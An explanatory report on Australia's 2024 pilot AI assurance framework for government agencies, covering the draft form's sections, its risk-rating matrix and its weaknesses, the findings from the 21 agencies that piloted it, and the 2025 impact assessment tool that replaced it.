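# Australia's 2024 pilot AI assurance framework and impact assessment for government agencies

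## Where the draft came from and what it asked

Australia's pilot AI assurance framework was a form that officials in federal agencies could use to assess the risks of a particular use of AI. It had 11 sections, with a guidance document under the same headings, and most of its questions followed Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the government published in 2019. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Australian Government on policy, standards and investment in digital technology, ran the pilot. According to *Findings and recommendations*, the core of the DTA's later report on the pilot, staff from 21 agencies volunteered to try the draft between September and November 2024. They assessed AI use cases, each of which was one application of an AI system to one purpose. For example, an agency that uses the same language model to summarise public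 submissions and to answer callers' questions has two use cases.

The AI in Government Taskforce wrote the draft. It was a temporary team that the DTA led jointly with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Two ministers announced it in September 2023, with 18 secondees from 11 agencies and up to six months to work on policies, standards and guidance for the whole public service (Digital Transformation Agency, 2023). It lasted until 30 June 2024, by which time it had drawn secondees from 12 agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, another part of the pilot report. The taskforce consulted interested agencies on the draft over several rounds, and the DTA resumed responsibility for the work after the taskforce closed.

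### Principles, a national framework and a policy

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) cover human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. Contestability means people can challenge the use or results of an AI system that significantly affects them. All eight principles are short and general. The fairness principle says AI systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly, but it doesn't explain how a team building a tool to screen job applicants could tell whether the tool is fair. The department now describes the principles in the past tense and points industry to guidance from October 2025, but the DTA still arranges its assessment questions around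 the principles.

In June 2023 Australia's federal, state and territory ministers for data and digital matters agreed to work towards a common approach to their governments' use of AI. A working group with federal and New South Wales chairs spent most of a year developing it, starting from an assurance framework that New South Wales had made mandatory in 2022. The result, the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), came out on 21 June 2024. "Assurance" here means checking, and being able to show with evidence, that an AI system is lawful, works as expected and has its risks under control. The national framework recommends practices for each of the eight principles and adds five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It avoids technical detail and leaves each government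 to develop its own process. Three days after publication, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) said that it would develop and pilot an Australian Government version.

The Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI policy) took effect on 1 September 2024, the month the pilot started. Its binding requirements applied to each agency as a whole. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Responsible choices*, every agency had 90 days to identify its accountable officials, the senior people responsible for carrying out the policy, and six months to publish a statement on how it adopts and uses AI. The policy also recommended staff training.

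The policy required each agency to name an official and publish a statement, but it let agencies decide how closely to examine any particular project, such as a new chatbot or a model that flags suspicious claims. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) worried that agencies with inconsistent practices would miss risks, which would damage public trust. It also worried that this loss of trust could hold back more complex uses of AI, where it expected the greater benefits. The draft framework was its proposed remedy. The day after the policy took effect, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) described the coming pilot as a test of how the government would identify, evaluate and manage AI uses with elevated risks.

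The draft and the policy seem to have come from the same programme, with the government making the agency-level duties binding while it was still testing the assessment of individual use cases. The taskforce's work also fed into the policy, and the taskforce had closed two months before the policy took effect. This timing suggests that the draft wasn't written to fix a policy that had proved too limited.

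### A form with a misleading name

The pilot AI assurance framework was a form for agencies to fill in, with boxes, word limits, yes-or-no questions and spaces for names and dates. Its title suggested a standing set of rules or a complete system for checking AI, and was easy to confuse with that of the national framework, a quite different document that had appeared three months earlier. Pilot participants raised the problem with the title, and the Digital Transformation Agency accepted in its pilot report that the document was an assessment form, meant to inform an agency's existing checks and not to provide "assurance" by itself. It renamed the later version the AI impact assessment tool to make clear that the tool complements existing risk management and does not replace it (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

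No agency had to use the draft. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Pilot Australian Government artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2024), an entry in the government's online catalogue of digital policies and standards, lists it as "not presently mandated". The draft also carried a notice that it might change and did not represent a final government position. The form often uses the word "must", but this applied only to agencies that had chosen to take part. Their existing obligations, including privacy law, human rights commitments and the AI policy itself, continued to apply.

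### Which use cases it covered

For its definition of AI, the draft relied on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition takes in any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It made no difference whether an agency had bought the system, built it or adapted it. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* to the draft, a use case was "covered" once it had reached the design stage and met any one of these criteria:

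- The whole-of-life cost of the project or service was likely to exceed A$10 million.
- The use of AI could possibly cause more than insignificant harm to individuals, communities, organisations or the environment.
- The AI would materially influence decision-making that affects any of them.
- The AI might interact directly with the public, or produce output that no human reviews before publication.
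- The DTA deemed the use case covered.

The cost threshold came from other federal digital policies and has little to do with the risks of AI, so a harmless system counted if it was expensive enough. A cheap chatbot on an agency's website also counted, under the fourth criterion. The third criterion was the broadest, because much of what any department does influences a decision about somebody.

Early experiments were exempt if they met certain conditions. They could not commit the agency to the use case, to later design decisions or to significant time and money. They could not risk harming anyone, or create or worsen a privacy or cybersecurity risk. Their outputs could not form the basis of policy advice, service delivery or regulatory decisions. A team testing a summarising tool on invented documents would easily have met these conditions, but the same trial on real client files might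 have failed the privacy condition. Agencies could also use the form for exempt projects, and the DTA encouraged them to start early.

### Who filled it in and who signed

An assessment contact officer oversaw the whole assessment and completed the form, usually with help from colleagues and sometimes with outside advice. At the end of section 3, an executive sponsor reviewed the officer's recommendation and signed to agree that a full assessment was or was not necessary. The sponsor did not sign the form again. After a full assessment, the file went to a lawyer and a governance body. The accountable official, a position the AI policy had just created, had no named role in the process.

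The agency had to review a completed form whenever the use case moved to another stage of its lifecycle, or when its scope, function or operational context changed significantly.

### Sections 1 to 3

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) limited section 1 of the form to basic information: the name of the use case, the lead agency, the two officers, a plain-language description in 200 words or less, and the type of AI technology in 100 words or less. The officer completing the form also marked the current lifecycle stage from a list the DTA adapted from the OECD: early experimentation (with a note that no assessment was necessary); design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; and retirement. The section ended with the date or milestone for the next review and a log of past reviews.

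Section 2, the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *2. Purpose and expected benefits*, covered wellbeing, the first of the eight principles. The officer stated the problem, how AI would address it, what might solve it without AI, who stood to gain or lose, and the expected benefits, in that order. The accompanying guidance told officers to leave AI out of the problem statement. Its example is an agency that receives too many public submissions to engage with their detail in good time. Stated that way, the problem could also be solved with extra staff or a better submission template. Lucy Poole, the DTA's general manager for strategy, planning and performance, explained in the agency's *DTA pilots new AI assurance framework* (2024) that a service without AI might be cheaper, more secure or more dependable.

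The form allowed 100 words for those alternatives and suggested 300 for the benefits of AI, although the officer was supposed to return to the comparison when describing the benefits. The guidance listed 13 types of stakeholders as prompts for a workshop, including bystanders, copyright owners, people who might deliberately misuse the system, and intermediaries such as tax agents whose work might change.

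In Section 3, the threshold assessment, the officer rated nine risks as low, medium or high. If any risk was rated above low, the use case had to go through the rest of the form.

### Sections 4 to 10

The next seven sections each covered one of the remaining principles. They contained 23 questions in total, and the officer answered most of them with yes, no or not applicable, plus an explanation.

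| Section | Number of questions | Examples, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Fairness | 2 | Do you have a clear definition of a fair outcome for this use of AI? Do you have a way to measure it? |
| 5. Reliability and safety | 7 | Can you explain why your data is suitable? Do you have clear processes for people to intervene or safely disengage the system? |
| 6. Privacy protection and security | 3 | Is any collection, use or disclosure of personal information necessary, reasonable and proportionate? |
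| 7. Transparency and explainability | 5 | Will people who interact with the system, or rely on its output, know that it is AI? |
| 8. Contestability | 2 | Is there a timely and accessible way to challenge an administrative action that the AI materially influenced? |
| 9. Accountability | 2 | Who is responsible for using the AI's insights and decisions, for monitoring its performance and for data governance? |
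| 10. Human-centred values | 2 | Have you taken legal advice, or otherwise made sure, that the use case is consistent with human rights obligations? |

Many of these questions concern whether something exists, such as a definition, a plan or a process. An officer with a poor monitoring plan could truthfully answer yes, and a reviewer could discover that the plan was poor only by reading the written explanation critically.

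The guidance made it harder to answer some questions superficially. The Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Fairness* distinguishes treating similar individuals alike from securing similar outcomes across demographic groups, and warns that definitions of fairness can conflict. An agency screening job applicants would have to choose a definition, record why, pick a matching measure and set a level below which it would intervene. Past hiring data may reflect discrimination, so a model that reproduces the data accurately can still be unfair.

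Contestability had the closest ties to administrative law. The Digital Transformation Agency's *8. Contestability* says an agency should notify people when AI materially influences an administrative action that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as a decision about a statutory benefit. The notice should mention the AI's influence and explain any rights of review. The form itself went further, with an instruction that nobody should lose a right, privilege or entitlement without an effective way to challenge the decision.

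Some questions were specific to Australia or to government. Section 5 required the officer to confirm that any use of Indigenous data, including outputs that relate to Indigenous people, was consistent with the federal Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data. Section 6 covered whether the system had authority to operate under the government's protective security rules. In section 9 the DTA recommended that, where feasible, no one person hold all three responsibilities in the table, and warned that operators might rely too heavily on automated results. It advised officers to leave the human rights question until after the other sections, when they would know more about how the system might affect people.

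An officer who rated all of a use case's risks as low did not have to answer these questions. The assessment could end after section 3, in which case the officer would have considered fairness or privacy only when rating the risks. The DTA reported that some pilot participants continued past section 3 with low-risk use cases anyway, as an exercise.

### Section 11: lawyers and governance bodies

In the last section, other people took over from the contact officer. A qualified legal adviser first had to state whether the use case and its use of data met legal requirements, a step that no agency completed during the pilot. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *11. Internal review and next steps* then provides for a summary table of every medium or high risk and every "no" from sections 4 to 10, with the agreed treatments and the residual risk (the risk left after treatment), so a "no"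 did not stop a project. The DTA's guidance on the section did not require a residual risk rating for "no" answers, so an agency could record that it had no way to measure fairness without indicating how much that mattered.

An internal governance body designated by the agency's head or board reviewed the table. It could accept medium risks, recommend further treatments or recommend against going ahead. If a high risk remained after that, the agency had to consider whether an external review would help. The reviewer could be someone elsewhere in the public service or an independent outsider. The agency then decided which of the reviewer's recommendations to adopt and whether to accept the remaining risk.

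An agency could thus proceed with a high-risk use case on its own authority if the use was lawful. In the national framework, the Australian Government had suggested that governments consider review bodies or AI risk committees for high-risk settings. The DTA hoped to learn from the pilot, among other things, whether federal agencies needed a central body of this kind.

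## The threshold risk questions and how they set a rating

The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* lists the nine risks that decided whether a use case needed a full assessment, with up to about 200 words for the officer to explain each rating. In plain words, the officer had to rate the risk that the AI would:

1. make government services less accessible or less inclusive
2. discriminate unfairly against people or groups
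3. reinforce stereotypes or demeaning portrayals of them
4. harm people, organisations or the environment
5. raise privacy concerns, because of how sensitive the data was, how much of it there was or where it came from
6. raise security concerns, because the data was sensitive or classified
7. raise security concerns, because of how the agency obtained or set up the system, or because of the system's own characteristics
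8. influence decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment
9. damage the government's reputation or public confidence in it.

The questions overlap, since discrimination is a kind of harm and almost anything on the list could damage public confidence. The overlap mattered less because officers didn't add the ratings up, so a second medium rating for the same problem had no effect.

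### The matrix

For each risk, the officer chose one of five likelihoods and one of five consequences, then read the rating from a matrix. The percentages below come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, an attachment to the draft's guidance.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
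| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Of the 25 cells, 6 were low, 11 were medium and 8 were high. A risk was rated low only if it had an insignificant consequence and a likelihood of 60% or less, a minor consequence and a likelihood of 30% or less, or a moderate consequence and a likelihood below 5%. A risk with a major or severe consequence was therefore at least medium even if it was rare, and so was a likely or almost certain risk even if its consequence was insignificant. An officer could end the assessment only if all nine risks were rated low.

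The percentages are less exact than they look because the DTA did not specify the period they cover. They refer to the chance that a risk will occur in the "foreseeable future", which suggests counting over the whole period of use. The period chosen can change the rating. Suppose a tool treats one job applicant in 1,000 unfairly. For any single applicant, the risk is rare, and with a minor consequence it rates low. Over 5,000 applicants, the chance of at least one unfair result is about 99%, and with the same minor consequence the risk rates medium.

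### What counts as minor or severe

The DTA described the five levels of consequence for each of the nine risks. For unfair discrimination, "insignificant" meant negligible instances that the agency found and dealt with before they caused harm. "Minor" meant limited, fairly isolated instances that affected a few people, with corrective measures keeping the impact down. "Moderate" meant discrimination that led to noticeable harm to certain people or groups and required targeted interventions. "Major" meant discrimination that caused tangible harm to several communities, and the government would need substantial reforms to rebuild trust. "Severe" meant pervasive, systemic discrimination across much of the population, with public outrage and possible legal action.

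These descriptions combine the depth of the harm, the number of people affected, the agency's response and the public's reaction, which don't always match in severity. A tool could disadvantage thousands of applicants for years without anyone noticing, so there would be no outrage or corrective measures. The officer would then have to decide which part of the description to follow. The scale for reputational risk depended mostly on politics. A consequence was minor if the government saw it as poor management, and severe if a minister expressed a loss of confidence in the agency.

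### Three choices after a medium or high rating

An officer who found a medium or high risk had three choices, according to the guidance that the Digital Transformation Agency published under the same title as the form's section:

- complete the full assessment
- amend the scope, function or risk controls of the use case until every risk was low
- decline to accept the risk and drop the use case.

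The option to amend gave teams a reason to make a project safer early, when changes are easier to make. A team could decide that its planned chatbot would not handle personal information, and so remove a privacy risk instead of documenting it at length. Teams could also lower a rating by adding risk controls, without narrowing what the system did. The DTA told officers to count controls that were "planned or in place", so a team could reach a low rating by promising a safeguard that it had not yet built.

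### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose an agency wants to rank job applicants using an AI model trained on its past hiring decisions. The officer thinks there is a 40% chance that the tool will noticeably disadvantage some group. The likelihood of discrimination is therefore "possible" and the consequence is "moderate". Together these give a medium risk rating, so the agency has to complete the full assessment.

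The officer then takes into account a plan for a manager to review every ranking before the agency draws up a shortlist. If the officer believes this review will make discrimination rare, the rating falls to low. If the other eight risks are also low and the executive sponsor agrees, the assessment ends.

This assumes that the manager's review is very effective. Lowering the likelihood from possible to unlikely would not be enough, because an unlikely risk with moderate consequences is still rated medium. To bring the likelihood from 40% to below 5%, the review would have to remove more than seven-eighths of the risk, and the officer could assert this in a short rationale without any test results. The officer could reach a low rating more easily by claiming that the review would make discrimination unlikely and keep its consequences minor, since the description of "minor" allows for corrective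 measures.

The eighth question is about influencing decisions. A tool that ranks job applicants is meant to influence hiring, so an officer who read the question literally would have rated the influence almost certain. The risk matrix has no low ratings for almost certain outcomes, so on this reading no tool designed to inform such decisions could have finished at section 3. However, the DTA described the consequences for this question as errors and harm resulting from decisions. An equally careful officer could reasonably have rated the likelihood of a harmful decision instead, and arrived at a low rating.

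### Rating the danger and the remedy together

Under the draft, officers had to rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments". Each rating therefore combined the officer's judgement of how dangerous the tool was with their judgement of how well the safeguards would work. A low rating could mean that the danger was small, or that it was large but the officer trusted the safeguards. A reviewer would have to read the rationale to find out which.

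The order of the form made this worse. The questions on measuring fairness and on human intervention might have exposed a weak safeguard, but they came after the threshold, so an officer who was confident in the safeguard could skip them. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s warning about over-reliance on automated results, one obvious way for a manager's review of a ranking to fail, also came later, in section 9. If a use case did continue, the DTA required an assessment of residual risk in section 11, using the same matrix. The same planned review could therefore lower the initial rating and later be listed as a treatment.

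In its report on the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged that rating risks after mitigation complicated the assessment and made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. Participants commented on this step more than on any other, and 43% of responses to a survey question about particularly challenging sections mentioned it.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) received only 23 survey responses, so 43% is about ten of them. Thirteen of the 23 concerned assessments that covered only the first three sections, so those respondents had few other sections to criticise. Participants' comments are more informative than the percentage. They said the ratings were too subjective and depended too much on the officer's value judgements and background knowledge. Less experienced officers tended to underrate risks or overlook ones they didn't know about. People who had worked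 in risk management, data governance or IT generally understood why the DTA was asking these questions, while others struggled to apply them to their own use case.

Inexperience seems to have led officers to rate risks too low, rather than to err equally in both directions. This is the more dangerous mistake because a low rating can end the process, while an overly high one creates extra work but leads to a full assessment that may reveal the error. The DTA suggested that mistaken low ratings might partly explain why so few use cases went past the threshold. It can't say how often this happened, because the pilot examined how agencies filled in the form, not the content of their assessments.

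### What changed in 2025

Officers using the AI impact assessment tool, version 1.0 of 1 December 2025 (the 2025 tool), first rate inherent risk. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), this is the risk before the agency applies any new controls, with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. Officers deal with residual risk in section 12, at the end of the full assessment.

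The DTA also narrowed the second of the three options for an officer who finds a medium or high risk. The officer can still complete the full assessment or drop the use case, but can now amend only its scope or function to reach a low rating. The DTA removed "risk controls" from that list, so a promise to add a safeguard should no longer be enough to avoid the full assessment.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) dropped the risk question about influencing decisions, leaving eight. The draft had covered influence twice, as a risk to rate and as a criterion for deciding which use cases to assess. Participants complained that the criterion was too broad. The DTA's updated AI policy kept the criterion but narrowed it to administrative decisions. These changes remove the confusion over whether a tool meant to inform decisions can ever be low risk. Officers no longer have to rate a tool's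 influence, but they must consider the danger of a bad decision under another heading, such as discrimination or harm.

Finally, the highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. A use case with seven low ratings and one high rating is therefore high-risk, and an officer can't lower the result by averaging the ratings. The AI policy also attaches extra duties to high-risk use cases after the threshold assessment.

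The job-applicant tool would be assessed differently under these rules. It is in scope whether or not hiring counts as an administrative decision, because it uses personal data. The officer again considers discrimination possible and moderate. The guidance refers officers to a matrix in the form but does not reproduce it, so it doesn't show whether the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) changed any of the cells. The draft's matrix appears unchanged on a separate, undated DTA page, *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which lists ten example risks, including influence on decisions and a new one about copyright. On that matrix, the rating is medium.

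This time the manager's planned review doesn't lower the rating. The agency has to complete the full assessment, and the officer records the effect of the review only in section 12, after answering questions about fairness, testing and other matters. To stop at the threshold questions, the agency would have to change what the tool does, for example by having the AI check applications for missing documents instead of ranking applicants.

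### How an officer could still reach low

The definition of inherent risk still includes some controls. If the agency's managers already review every shortlist as a normal part of recruitment, the officer could count that review as a baseline control. The officer might then rate discrimination as rare in likelihood and moderate in consequence, and the assessment could end where it did under the draft. But the review may work less well when managers start from a machine's ranking than it did when they read applications in no particular order. The DTA's definition does not require evidence that a standard control will work for the new use.

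The line between a control and a function is also unclear. An agency could describe its project as "AI ranks applicants, and a manager decides". Human review would then be part of the function, which officers are supposed to take into account, even though only the project's description had changed.

The consequence scale also still makes some allowance for remedies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, which accompanies the 2025 tool, keeps the draft's descriptions for discrimination. The description of a minor consequence still includes the assumption that corrective measures will limit the impact, so an officer who expects the agency to respond well can choose a lower level. A stricter scale would describe only the harm and leave the agency's response for the residual rating.

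Officers also still choose the likelihood and the consequence themselves, though the Digital Transformation Agency has given them more help. It now tells them to consider system failure, misuse and unintended consequences, and it still advises them to choose the higher rating when in doubt. It also says they should seek peer review from colleagues and, where necessary, advice from experts, whom they list in section 1 of the form. This is a sensible response to the complaint that officers can be unaware of gaps in their own knowledge. But consulting experts is not mandatory, and an officer who is unaware of a risk may see no reason to ask about it.

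The DTA's pilot report proposed developing a checklist of features that would automatically raise a use case's rating above low, along with examples of low-, medium- and high-risk uses. The guidance on the risk ratings contains neither. The nearest equivalent is a list in the AI policy of seven areas that agencies should consider carefully when deciding whether a use case is in scope. These include recruitment, law enforcement, health and education, but the policy says that uses in these areas are "not automatically high-risk". An officer who gives the ranking tool eight low ratings can therefore still recommend ending the assessment. A checklist that included "ranks or scores individual people" would have prevented this.

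New South Wales, whose earlier framework was the starting point for the national one, has moved closer to automatic rules. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state's Office for AI said that its new framework replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that "automatically" determines how much oversight a use of AI needs based on its risk. The new process could also cut evaluation times from days to under half an hour.

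The officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence, and the federal matrix determines the rating from them. Both choices are estimates. Two officers are much more likely to agree on whether a tool ranks people, or was trained on past hiring decisions, than on whether discrimination has a 4% or a 40% chance of occurring. But fixed rules based on such facts can miss a danger that their designers didn't foresee and that a careful officer might have caught. The federal tool could have used both, with a short list of features that rule out a low rating and the officer's judgement for everything else.

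## What 21 agencies found when they tried the draft

The agencies in the pilot ranged from very large ones, such as Services Australia and the Australian Taxation Office, to small specialist bodies such as the Australian Institute of Family Studies. Some had not adopted any AI tools, and others had used AI for years. The Digital Transformation Agency lists all 21 in *Appendix A* to the pilot report and says another agency expressed interest but withdrew.

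At least three of these volunteers had helped produce the draft. The DTA tested its own form. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had jointly led the taskforce that wrote it, and the Tax Office had lent the taskforce staff, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). Staff at these agencies may well have found the form easier to follow than newcomers would.

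### How the DTA ran the pilot

The DTA extended the pilot from two months to three. Several agencies asked to join after it began, and four joined in October. The DTA interviewed participants that month and again between late November 2024 and January 2025. It also asked them to complete a survey after each assessment. Some agencies also volunteered their assessment documents.

The Digital Transformation Agency had five objectives:

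1. to test whether the draft helped agencies find and reduce the risks of particular uses of AI, so that the government could set an example
2. to find out how clear, quick and easy the form was, and improve it
3. to identify gaps
4. to gather evidence on whether to make assessment compulsory, how to treat AI already in use, and whether high-risk uses needed central oversight
5. to make the draft and the AI policy better known across the public service.

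The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released its report, *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*, on 17 November 2025, almost a year after the pilot ended and two weeks before the 2025 tool replaced the draft.

### What the agencies assessed

Participants reported 43 assessments. 22 ended at the threshold, 14 went further, and agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. The DTA called the 14 "extended" because no agency finished one. Only two use cases were rated high-risk. Some of the extended assessments covered low-risk use cases, so the DTA's figures don't show how many use cases were rated medium-risk.

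In the DTA's breakdown by agency, one agency reported no assessments, ten reported one each, five reported two each, three reported three each, one reported five and one reported eight. These add up to 42, one fewer than the DTA's total. The difference is minor, but the breakdown shows how little experience agencies had with the form. Of the 21 agencies, 11 tried it once or not at all, and two supplied 13 of the 42 assessments.

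Most of the use cases were simple, low-risk ideas at an early stage that did not use or produce sensitive data. Only a few participants assessed a system already in production. Participants told the DTA that their agencies were reluctant to pursue higher-risk AI, partly because a mistake could cause harm or damage the agency's reputation.

But some of the same agencies were already using AI for more consequential purposes. *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of a parliamentary report by the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, describes how the Department of Home Affairs used AI to predict risk in the visa program and to identify fraudulent documents. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry used it to look for biosecurity risks in descriptions of imported cargo. The DTA acknowledged that pilot agencies might have had other use cases that they lacked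 the time or staff to assess. The small number of high ratings is therefore weak evidence of how much high-risk AI these agencies had.

### Why no agency completed the legal review

None of the 14 extended assessments passed the legal review in section 11. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies' legal teams wanted to know more precisely which legal aspects they were approving. A single use of AI can raise questions of privacy, discrimination, copyright and administrative law.

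Time was also short. Legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and longer on complex matters. Some agencies would have had to buy outside legal advice. The pilot was voluntary, so more urgent work took priority. A longer pilot would have given the lawyers more time, but they would still have had to work out what they were certifying.

Only a handful of extended assessments reached the internal governance body, which approved none of them. Participants based their comments on these last steps mainly on reading the instructions. The DTA therefore had less practical evidence about this part of the form than about any other, although it mattered most for risky projects.

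Participants tested the executive sponsor's sign-off at the threshold stage. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) found that approval was fairly straightforward when the form went to a chief information officer or equivalent, but senior executives in policy or business areas needed more briefing and time. Participants were also unsure whether the sponsor should come from the technical or business side of the agency, and how to involve the accountable official. The DTA suggested that the chief information officer or accountable official might approve the technical aspects, while the business area confirmed that the project fitted its policy objectives.

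### What participants reported in the survey

Sixteen agencies returned the 23 surveys, and 10 of the surveys were about extended assessments. Some agencies combined several similar assessments in one survey, so the number of surveys doesn't match the number of use cases.

Participants liked the guidance more than the process. They gave the guidance one of the top two ratings for helpfulness in 20 of the 23 surveys, and gave the clarity of the questions one of the top two in 16. The highest rating for the process's usefulness in ensuring responsible AI was four out of five, which it received in 13 surveys. It received a three in eight surveys and a lower rating in two.

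Most participants found the form quick to fill in. In 20 survey responses, they reported taking five working days or less, and in 12 they reported involving no more than four people. One agency took more than 20 working days and involved more than 20 of its officials, including specialists in privacy, law, fraud and cybersecurity, as well as the software supplier. The time for the whole process, including approvals, is much less certain because the DTA asked about both durations in a single text box, and 11 responses gave no overall figure. Five gave a figure of 11 to 20 days.

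The DTA also asked seven yes-or-no questions. It published the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of surveys:

| Question, in paraphrase | Yes | No | Not applicable or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone approving the assessment ask for more information first? | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Did you need to consult specialists? | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Did the draft help you identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
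| Did it help you manage risks that existing processes would not have? | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Did you change the project as a result? | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Did you have trouble using the document? | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Was your agency's existing governance sufficient to oversee this use of AI? | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The DTA labelled the results as covering 23 surveys, but each row adds up to 22. The label can't be right, because several answers were exactly 50%, and half of 23 is not a whole number. One respondent skipped the question about missed risks, and the DTA seems to have left that survey out of the whole table. This explains why the report gives both 65% (15 of 23) and 68% (15 of 22) for the same question.

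The small discrepancy affects one of the DTA's claims. The DTA wrote that more than half of the surveys reported help with managing risks, but the table shows exactly half.

Respondents reported a change to the project in nine of the 22 surveys (41%). This is stronger evidence that the draft was useful than a rating of four out of five, because changing a project takes effort. But the DTA doesn't describe the changes, which could have been anything from a clearer notice to a redesign.

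The finding on missed risks depends on participants' own judgement of what their usual processes would have caught. The DTA did not test that judgement by assessing the same use cases with those processes alone. It reported that the newly identified risks included some about fairness, transparency and explainability, which ordinary IT and security checks could plausibly miss.

Respondents said the draft had revealed new risks in 15 of the 22 surveys, and that existing governance was sufficient in 15, so at least eight surveys included both answers. Both can be true because a committee can be capable of overseeing a project and still miss a risk that nobody has raised. In such agencies, the form may have been most useful for the questions it gave people who already had the authority to act on the answers.

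### What the pilot did not test

The DTA set out to learn whether officials could use the form, and the pilot gave it reasonable evidence that they could, at least for simple cases. The pilot's scope did not include checking whether their ratings were right. The DTA could have checked this by asking two officers to rate the same use case independently, or by having specialists re-rate some of the use cases that stopped at the threshold. The second check might have shown how often officers had rated risks too low.

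No participants tried reassessment, because no use case changed enough during the three-month pilot to require it. They doubted that a review at every lifecycle stage would be practical, and asked whether each one would mean redoing the whole form and getting a new signature. The Digital Transformation Agency proposed setting minimum review intervals in the AI policy and giving examples of changes that should trigger a review.

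### The audit of the Tax Office

On 24 February 2025, nine months before the DTA released its report, the Australian National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, published an audit of AI governance at the Tax Office, a pilot participant. It judged the Tax Office's arrangements "partly effective". The Tax Office had 43 of its own AI models in production in May 2024. As of August, 74% of its models lacked a completed data ethics assessment.

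The Tax Office's internal policy already required staff to apply its data ethics framework to all data activities, including AI, but this did not ensure that the assessments were done. The auditors found that the office had no effective way to monitor whether staff followed the framework. They also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14 recently deployed models they examined.

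None of the 43 models made fully automated decisions, but seven automatically selected cases for compliance action. Even if an official made the final decision in those cases, the model would already have influenced whose affairs the office examined.

The office also had no complete list of its uses of AI, and even a good form can't help an agency assess a use it has overlooked. In September 2024 the office told the auditors that it had no uses beyond those it had already disclosed. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. It had since retired the original models, but in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data.

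The Tax Office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to complete the missing ethics assessments. It uses technology more extensively than most agencies and can't represent the whole government, but other agencies had gaps too. Of 56 federal bodies that reported using AI by June 2024, only 15 had internal policies on assurance.

### The four recommendations

The DTA's first recommendation was to make impact assessment mandatory for AI use cases, with some flexibility for agencies' different circumstances. The second was to improve the risk questions, add guidance and have officers rate inherent risk. The third was to change the legal review so that agencies would consider the legal aspects effectively and lawyers would know what they were approving. The fourth was to consult other experts on further updates and take account of outside developments, such as the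 Tax Office audit and the public accounts committee's report.

Part of the case for making AI assurance mandatory came from participants, who told the DTA that clear and consistent requirements would help agencies adopt AI and build public trust. Without them, agencies hesitated to invest in complex projects because they had no agreed way to show that their use of AI was safe. The pilot also showed the weakness of a voluntary process, as busy agencies put other work first.

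Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had also pressed for stronger rules. Its inquiry began in September 2024, the month the pilot started, and its report dates from February 2025. In the *Chair's foreword*, Linda Burney wrote of the committee's "very grave concern" that without effective and coordinated governance now, AI would soon outpace the government's ability to govern it. In its *List of recommendations*, the committee asked for a government working group, convened within 12 months, to consider mandatory rules and who should enforce them, but it did not ask for such rules outright.

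### Disputes over scope and oversight

Some agencies objected to assessing AI they already used. They said they would have to go back over dozens of use cases, and wanted any duty to apply only to new ones. The Digital Transformation Agency rejected this exemption as inconsistent with the government's commitment to build public trust, and suggested a transition period of up to 18 months instead. The Tax Office audit supports rejecting the exemption, because the models without ethics assessments were already in production and affecting taxpayers, and would have been exempt.

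Some large agencies already had extensive risk processes and dedicated staff, and complained that parts of the form duplicated this work. But they also told the DTA that the draft had helped them find risks their own processes had missed. The DTA responded by allowing flexibility in how agencies adopt the tool. This would avoid some repetition, but it could also let an agency keep using a process that had already missed risks.

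Participants also worried that the definition of AI might cover old systems that follow fixed rules. The DTA agreed to consider clearer advice on the difference between these systems and AI. The committee also wanted clear definitions, with separate guidance for different technologies. Excluding rules-based systems would reduce the workload, but systems that don't count as AI can also cause harm. Witnesses to the committee's inquiry repeatedly cited Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised automated debts against welfare recipients without using AI.

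The DTA decided that the pilot had not provided strong evidence for a new mechanism to oversee high-risk uses centrally, because agencies had reported only two high-risk assessments. It said the question might be worth revisiting if such uses became more common. Two assessments are a poor basis for a decision either way, since the agencies had chosen mostly simple cases, and any agency that mistook a high risk for a low one would have made central oversight seem less necessary.

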